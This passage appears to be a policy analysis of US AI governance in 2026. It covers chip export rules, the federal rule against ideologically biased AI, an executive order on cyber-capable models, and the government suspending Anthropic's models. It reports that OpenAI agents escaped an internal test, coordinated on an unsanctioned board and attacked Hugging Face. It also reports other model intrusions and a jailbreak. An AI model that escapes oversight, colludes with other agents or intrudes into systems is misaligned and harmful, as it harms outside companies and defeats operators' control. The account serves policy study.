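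Suppose a cloud provider has 200,000 AI chips and rents 150,000 of them to a lab that is training a model. The provider has also promised the military 100,000 in an emergency. Even if it cut off all its other customers, it would have to take 50,000 chips from the lab. The lab could resume training later from a saved copy, but a competitor with its own data centres might not lose any time.

The military already has a similar arrangement with airlines. In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, carriers promise aircraft for emergencies and in return can compete for peacetime transport contracts. The Defense Department used the fleet in the Gulf War and in the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. Cloud providers might accept such terms to win military business.

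Officials might not need the cloud providers' consent. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can already require a company to put defence contracts ahead of other orders. An agreement would mainly settle the details in advance, such as how much capacity the military gets, how quickly and at what price. It would also be harder for a provider to challenge in court than an unexpected order.

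It is unclear which events would trigger an agreement. The White House said the purpose was to prepare for "a significant conflict", but presidents declare national emergencies for much less. The plan itself cites the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. A developer that rents computing power would be much better protected if an agreement named the events that could trigger it and required compensation for interrupted customers.

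### The chips sold to China

America's AI Action Plan called denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". About a week earlier, Nvidia had announced that officials would again let it sell its H20 chip to China. The administration had stopped those sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

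Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 percent share. American export rules compare chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800, more than six times as much.

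In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it would consider licences to export the chips to China case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the amount of that chip sold to American customers. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not leave American buyers short, which protected developers competing for the same chips.

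Lutnick had defended the H20 sales by arguing that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. Supporters also argue that each sale denies revenue to Huawei and helps fund Nvidia's research. The White House made a similar case for exports to allies, warning that countries without access to American AI would turn to America's rivals.

Critics reply that Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else, so selling it to them helps them catch up. Anthropic had objected even to the weaker H20. The critics' case is stronger for the H200, because a developer can use large numbers of them to train advanced models. Both arguments depend on what Chinese companies would do without American chips. The sales do the United States little harm if those companies would quickly get equivalent chips from Huawei, but undermine the plan's policy if they would otherwise have to train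 smaller models.

Early sales were too small to settle the question. Nvidia's H20 revenue fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October, after Chinese officials discouraged purchases. In February 2026 the company told investors it had American approval for small amounts of H200 chips but had not yet earned revenue from them. Beijing's willingness to give up the chips counts against Lutnick's argument, because a government building its own chip industry will try to avoid depending on Nvidia.

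### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The administration restricted this on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Unusually, the bureau, which enforces export controls at the Commerce Department, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

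US officials had disagreed over how hard to press China. The Hindustan Times relays a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick had been reluctant to anger Beijing during trade talks. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that his department and others had wanted to list Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, among companies suspected of smuggling. Senator Maria Cantwell asked why Commerce had not acted after a classified warning about Megaspeed in May. Trump defended Lutnick.

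An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch report carried by The Vanguard USA. At full speed, 750 such chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting requirement. The limit is therefore far below what a company would need to train a model with that much computation in a reasonable time.

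Linked data centres count together, and chips that arrived before the rule also count, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that already sells this much computing to a Chinese company has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign.

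A company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. This would be a poor way to train one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it could work for running a finished model for customers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A company might claim that exemption for chips it uses for something else, and a location check would not reveal it.

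The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments, so an American developer can keep building data centres there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates comes under a new licence requirement, with an exception for deals between preapproved companies.

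The rule also formally repealed Biden's January 2025 export framework, which the government had never enforced. The framework included a control on exporting advanced model weights. American developers that want to run a closed model in a foreign data centre no longer have to worry that officials will start enforcing that control.

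## Selling to the government: the rule against ideological bias

The purchasing condition is the plan's most direct demand about models' answers, because it concerns whether they lean to one side on race, history or politics. A frontier developer that sells a chatbot to a federal agency may have to change how its models answer questions, but it can accept federal land or export help without doing so.

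### Two principles and a way around the second

In Executive Order 14319, Trump based this condition on two "Unbiased AI Principles". The text in the Federal Register defines them as follows:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully and put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. It must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
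- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

The exception at the end makes the second principle narrower than the phrase "woke AI" suggests, because a developer may openly build in a viewpoint. Trump told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. The word "intentionally" narrows the developer's duty further, since it excludes any slant a model picks up from its training text without anyone planning it. The requirement that the model be neutral has no such limit.

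Trump gave three examples of the problem. One AI model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Two of these examples involve images, but the order's requirements cover only models that write text. Agencies decide whether to extend the rule to image generators.

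The order's definition of DEI is broad. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which almost anyone would call a flaw, but also "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate. A model may describe that research when a user asks for it. But if it raises unconscious bias unprompted in an answer about hiring, an official has to decide whether that is ideology or relevant information.

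### What the budget office told agencies to collect

The budget office held listening sessions with industry, according to Government Executive (2025). Its director, Russell Vought, then issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. Its version of the second principle omits the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order.

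Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things: its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Frontier developers already publish most of this, so meeting this minimum takes them little extra work.

An agency that wants more assurance, for instance about a chatbot that the public will use, may also ask for:

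- the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the training steps that affect factual accuracy;
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests;
- any training or development done outside the United States;
- any change made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one.

The last item covers American states as well as foreign countries, so a lab that had adjusted its model for a state law might have to disclose that to a federal buyer. The memo tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Its bias tests are on the optional list, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates the memo when it describes it as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

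Vought also told agencies to label the relevant requirements "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment. The label helps an agency end a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. It could also matter under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false statements only if they are material to a payment.

Agencies had to include the terms in every new solicitation immediately and, where possible, add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. By 11 March 2026 each agency had to update its purchasing policies and give its staff a way to report biased answers. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, but the order has no end date.

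The memo has substantial exceptions. It does not bind national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or the command of troops, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there too. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. Agencies also do not have to apply the terms to a model they get under a free open-source licence, though they should check the model first. A free Chinese model, even one with the censorship that CAISI had measured, would therefore be subject only to the agency's own check.

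Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms fit the text, since the government relies mostly on documents the vendor has written, and a contract signed before December 2025 could run for years without the terms if no extension triggered them.

### The purchasing agency's three attempts at a clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's largest marketplace for commercial products, had to turn the principles into contract language. This took three attempts, and GSA ended up asking for much less than it first proposed.

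| Version | Standard for the model | Effort required of the contractor | When GSA could suspend use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Truthful, neutral and nonpartisan, with DEI named as a dogma | "Commercial efforts" | Until the contractor fixes the problem |
| June 2026 draft | Truthful, neutral and nonpartisan, without naming DEI | Must ensure it | Until the contractor fixes the problem |
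| Final clause, September 2026 | Accurate, objective and open about uncertainty | "Reasonable efforts" | At any time |

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government test a contractor's system at any time with its own questions and keep those questions secret. Separately from its demands on bias, it would have barred a system from refusing a government request because of the developer's "discretionary policies".

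The June draft was stricter on neutrality. GSA removed the "commercial efforts" qualifier (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The draft also barred contractors from embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). No developer can promise to keep such judgments out of a model trained on a large part of the internet. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it.

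GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It covers contracts in which a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It drops the ban on partisan judgments. The government can still run automated checks for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must still supply documents on the "unbiased AI principles" when asked, although the clause no longer lists the principles.

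GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and plans a formal rulemaking with public comment. GSA also cannot change the order, so another agency writing its own contract could choose terms closer to the June draft.

### A chatbot and a complaint about the minimum wage

Suppose a lab wants to sell a chatbot to a civilian agency under an $8 million order through GSA in November 2026. The chatbot would answer the public's questions about workplace rules.

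The lab hands over its use policy, model card, user guides and a feedback address. Because the public will use the chatbot, the agency also asks for the system prompt, a description of the filters and the lab's own bias tests. If the lab sells through a reseller, the reseller has to get these from the lab, which may not want to share them. The agency then awards the order with GSA's clause in it and marks the bias terms as material.

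In January an employee asks the chatbot whether a higher minimum wage would be good policy. It gives three paragraphs in favour and one sentence against. The employee uses the agency's reporting channel. (A member of the public would have to use the lab's feedback address, because the memo requires an internal channel only for agency users.)

The agency first has to work out what, if anything, the lab did wrong. Economists disagree about the effects on jobs, so the model's answer probably failed to acknowledge uncertainty. But the system prompt does not mention wages, and the lab can show that it tested the model for balance. One lopsided answer would not prove that the lab had failed to make reasonable efforts.

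The agency runs 400 pairs of questions, each pair asking for the same help from opposite sides of an issue. The chatbot treats both sides equally in 360 pairs, or 90 percent. The order, the memo and GSA's clause do not set a passing score, so the contracting officer has to decide whether 90 percent is good enough. The lab would probably offer to add an instruction telling the chatbot to give both sides of disputed policy questions, and that would probably settle the matter.

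If the lab refused, the agency could suspend the chatbot, give the lab reasonable time to fix the problem, and then end the order for default. If removing the system cost $3 million, Executive Order 14319 would have a vendor that broke the terms pay for it. But GSA's final clause caps the lab's share at 25 percent of the purchase, or $2 million, so the agency would have to pay the other $1 million. Under the March draft, the lab would have owed the whole amount, as long as the cost was reasonable.

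### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Researchers and companies have measured political bias in several ways, and the results depend on the method.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the leading models leaned left. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted, which suggests a simple change to the system prompt can help.

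*Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used pairs of requests like those in the chatbot example. Anthropic's own models treated both sides alike in about 95 percent of pairs, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4. *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) used about 500 questions, some neutral and some politically charged, and scored the answers for faults such as offering a personal opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias.

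The company results look much better than the public's ratings, but the two measure different things. OpenAI's tiny percentage covers all ChatGPT traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics. The pairs test catches unequal treatment but would miss a model that described both sides in one side's vocabulary. Each company also used its own AI model to grade its tests. Anthropic published its questions and method so that others could repeat the test, which partly answers Hickok's objection to self-evaluation.

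Equal treatment is also the wrong target for some questions. A model that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism would be balanced but inaccurate. The order does not say which principle takes priority when the two conflict. Officials can usually decide by checking whether reliable evidence exists, but people who disagree about politics often disagree about whether it does.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the final clause with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (FedScoop, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The measurements support a milder criticism. Testers can detect a large difference between models, such as the one between Llama 4 and Gemini, but they cannot show that a model is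 neutral and have not agreed on where an acceptable slant becomes a violation.

### Does the rule burden speech?

The administration argues that a buyer may insist on an accurate product. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise the law does not need the developer's opinions. The order applies only to federal purchases, and it lets developers keep a viewpoint if they disclose it.

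The Supreme Court has given the government latitude to decide what it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it allowed rules that kept federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. But in 2013 it struck down a condition that made groups fighting HIV abroad adopt the government's view of prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. Both cases concerned grants, so they apply here only by analogy. They suggest that a neutrality instruction on an agency's own copy of a chatbot would probably survive a legal challenge, while a demand that a developer retrain the model it sells to everyone would be more open to challenge. Courts have also not settled whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech.

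Critics worry more about informal pressure than about a lawsuit. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, approved of testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could label a view they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause still left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", though much less than the drafts had.

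Their concern is reasonable because a developer usually builds one model for all its customers. A lab that expected federal officials to dislike an answer might change it for everyone, even without being ordered to. The narrower clause reduces that incentive but does not remove it, because GSA can suspend a model at any time and the contractor cannot know which answers officials will test.

### Contracts refused or ended

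Neither the order nor the memo requires agencies to publish complaints about bias or to announce when they refuse or end a contract because of it. An agency could simply choose another bidder. FedScoop's two reports on the final clause do not mention any contract refused or ended on these grounds, but GSA had only just issued the clause. A company would also have good reason to resolve a complaint quietly.

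The best-known break between the government and an AI company in 2026 was reportedly over military use, not ideological bias. Agencies had to stop using Anthropic's models after the dispute, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

If the rule is working as the White House intended, agency records should show complaints that led to corrected answers, and the models agencies buy should score better than they did in 2025 on a fixed set of paired questions. The critics' fear would look justified if most complaints were about accurate answers that officials found politically unwelcome.

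### The edit to NIST's risk framework

Alongside the purchasing condition, the White House recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, the government's main guide to AI risk, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. NIST published the framework in January 2023 as voluntary advice on how organisations can find, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems. It advises them to prioritise diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages these risks, and to assess the environmental impact of training models. A 2024 companion on generative AI covers false and misleading content.

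Supporters of the edit can argue that a technical standard should not take positions on contested social policy, especially if the government expects its contractors to be neutral. That argument is stronger for removing the advice on workforce diversity than for removing references to misinformation. The first principle in Trump's order is truthfulness, and a developer that wants a truthful model has to test whether it spreads falsehoods, whatever the guide calls them. The recommendation also leaves in place the framework's wider advice on managing harmful bias, and a hiring tool that rejected applicants because of their race would still break civil rights law.

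A developer can keep running tests that NIST no longer mentions, so the direct effect would be small. The indirect effect could be larger, because other rules refer to NIST's documents. Texas's AI law, for example, offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with the latest version of the generative AI companion. If NIST cut misinformation from that document too, a company could qualify for the defence without addressing that risk.

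GSA's final clause, issued 14 months after the plan, still uses version 1.0 of the framework to define which subcontractors it covers, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Federal buyers were therefore still relying on the 2023 edition, including the passages the White House wanted NIST to remove.

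## Did control tighten in 2026?

The purchasing rule applies only to developers that want federal customers. During 2026 the government also began to influence which models companies could release to everyone else. In June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, less than a year after the White House had published a plan that required no licence, test or waiting period for new models.

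### Two alarms

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own, so Anthropic gave it only to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software. By early May the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve these customers and the government.

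Officials were also rethinking their position on testing. The Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos Preview and other advanced models. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the administration was weighing whether to require the Pentagon to safety-test models that federal, state and local governments use.

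The second alarm came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the evaluators found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed three intrusions by its own models and, in September, a fourth.

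Mythos Preview made officials worry about what a criminal or a foreign spy could do with a model. The attack on Hugging Face raised a second worry, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. The government's one binding order on a model addressed misuse by people, and the government has responded to the risk of agents acting without instructions mostly with voluntary measures.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

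The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May, while officials disagreed about how far to go, according to Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*. The shelved draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

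1. **A classified benchmark.** Officials develop a secret way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
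3. **Early access.** Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch. Suppose a lab planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Officials could get access to it from 30 January, two months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so the lab could offer three days, or none.

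The process does not let officials refuse a release. The plan had asked for tests of weapons risks as well as cyber risks, but the NSA designates models only for their cyber capabilities. A model that helped people make pathogens, or that deceived its operators, would not qualify on those grounds. The order does not mention CAISI, which the plan had put in charge of testing frontier models. The following week, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

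Section 3 ends with a clause saying that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But the clause limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

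Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That wording fits a criminal who uses a chatbot better than a company whose agents attack someone without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did the following month.

Another section called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July without naming any participating companies. The clearinghouse relies on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to lapse on 30 September, and a senior official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

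### Two blows to Anthropic

The first hard measure of 2026 against a frontier developer was a response to its safeguards, not to a dangerous capability. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic because the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Straight Arrow News reported. The Pentagon sought to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might endanger the systems they serve. A company with this label can lose more than one contract, because other government suppliers may avoid it too.

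The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. In August the administration was still defending the designation in federal courts.

Control tightened a second time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version of its more capable model Mythos 5, that week. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent it a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. According to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued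 for the government's records, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic believed the trigger was a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a jailbreak, and that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

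Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw. But officials could have tested and answered its comparison with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic said they had given the company only verbal evidence. If Anthropic was right, the order kept little hacking capability from foreign spies, because they could have used GPT-5.5 instead.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reports that officials issued the directive after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. One official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

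The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of American export controls of this kind. While the controls were in place, Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security, and the department let some government-approved "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

### A request that OpenAI accepted

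On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day.

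The government imposed no penalty and apparently issued no order, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models for refusing a similar request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described OpenAI as acting under pressure and warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell their models.

The order against Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. The best evidence would be messages between OpenAI and officials from those two weeks. If an official mentioned the Anthropic case, the request was close to an order.

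### The unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official told reporters two days later that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. On 4 August Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the text as a draft and wrote that it was unclear whether it was final.

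Keeping the benchmark classified is easy to defend, since publishing it could show developers how to stay just below the threshold and show attackers which skills matter. There is less reason to keep the framework secret, because the White House acknowledged that it was unclassified and it presumably contains ordinary terms, such as confidentiality rules and how companies submit a model. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also unclear which trusted partners would get early access and whether foreign governments could qualify.

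Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, list of participants and legal basis on 7 August. It sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. It had not appeared by 13 October. The National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

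Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration letting the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election. Nobody has reported such a case, but outsiders could not easily discover one because they do not know the criteria or the names. Secrecy also hides any weakness in the tests. The AI Now Institute judged from leaked details that the framework missed many core safety concerns, but researchers cannot confirm or refute that without the framework's text.

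### What followed the break-ins

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosures led to four main responses from the government. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The commission can legally demand documents, so a company cannot decline as it can with CAISI. The investigation is also something of a reversal, since the White House had asked in the plan for a review of the commission's existing AI cases to reduce burdens on industry.

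The second response was an accord that Trump and technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it has no legal force.

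Third, on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, so he helps to coordinate policy with the labs while his agency investigates them. The force had 120 days to report on risks and on the federal role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so its report is due in about February 2027. The charter asks for stronger responses to incidents "under existing authorities", which does not suggest that the White House wants new powers over developers.

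Finally, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass its operator's limits. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security settings, and to start or resume training only when their leaders are satisfied with the controls. These practices are the closest the government has come to guidance for companies on loss of control.

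On 3 December the task force met six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which attended the August briefing on the framework, was not among them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the dates they set:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter other systems unexpectedly.
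- **By 31 January 2027**, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. They also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

These dates are more specific than anything the plan set for developers. But the companies hire the auditors, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding, so a company that missed a date would break a public promise but no law.

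### Where the acts of 2026 fall on the ladder

The table places the year's main acts, including November's limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, on the ladder of control drawn from the AGI scenarios.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Rung | Developer's freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Pentagon blacklists Anthropic | Condition of sale | Anthropic refused the terms and lost business |
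| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Request | Participation is voluntary |
| 12 June | Commerce Department cuts off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding order | None, until the department lifted the order on 30 June |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | Request | Free in law, but two weeks after the order to Anthropic |
| August | Framework for reviewing covered models | Request | Free in law, on terms the public cannot see |
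| September | Federal Trade Commission investigation | Binding order, where the commission demands documents | Only by challenging the demand |
| 29 September | White House accord | Request | Free in law, at some cost in reputation |
| 16 October | Practices for AI control incidents | Request | Free |
| 19 November | Limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies | Binding order | None, but the rule covers chips and not models |

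The government issued a binding order on a model only once. There is no public evidence that officials worked in a lab's management or security team, as in *AI 2027*, or that the government used the Defense Production Act to move computing power between companies.

### The case that the forecasters were right about the mechanism

In both AGI forecasts, officials change their minds when a model becomes useful as a weapon. In reality, that happened about ten months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, the administration, which had repealed Biden's reporting duty, was considering compulsory Pentagon tests. It later issued a binding order, citing the danger of the model in foreign hands.

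Several details also match. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected the executive branch to act alone, and none of the actions in the table needed a new law. In their scenario, the government requires security clearances, and some foreign employees lose access to the models as a result. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using two of the company's models. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also thought fear of China would discourage officials from stopping AI development. Clayton gave a similar reason for the new task force's priorities, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)).

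The Center for American Progress, which is highly critical of Trump, makes the broadest claim of this kind, arguing that no single step created a licensing regime but that "together they amount to one". On this view, the order against Anthropic is a standing threat, so later requests do not need their own penalties. The GPT-5.6 release fits this account well, but two releases in one month are a small sample, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot count how many models officials have delayed since August.

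### The case that nothing so systematic is happening

Transformer accepts that the government has created a licensing regime but calls it "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". The timing supports this, since officials acted against Fable 5 on 12 June, before the 1 August deadline for the benchmark that would show which models were dangerous. They apparently acted because of a jailbreak report from Amazon. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result "chaotic".

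Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would be clumsy, so clumsiness alone does not count against the forecasts. Its uneven treatment of companies is a bigger problem for them. In both forecasts, the government draws the leading labs closer because it needs them. In 2026, however, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, one of the strongest American developers, over its usage policy, and four months later the Commerce Department took the company's models off the market. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the Commerce Department acted out of concern about safety or dislike of Anthropic. If dislike played a large part, the episode is weak evidence of how officials would treat a company they got on with.

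The response to the break-ins is the strongest evidence against the forecasters. Models from two leading labs had attacked outside companies without instructions, which is closer to losing control of AI than anything the plan had anticipated. Officials knew this by August. In the scenario, suspicion of a single model was enough to bring officials into the company's management, but Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and accepted a promise from the companies. Open-weight models also remained outside the framework.

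Control did not build up steadily either. In *AI 2027*, each new power mostly stays in place and makes the next one easier to take. In 2026, the strongest measure lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview. These short delays suggest that officials mainly wanted to give defenders time to repair their software. Such delays would give a government influence over release dates, but it could delay launches by two or three weeks for years without ever running a lab.

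### Which future acts would decide it

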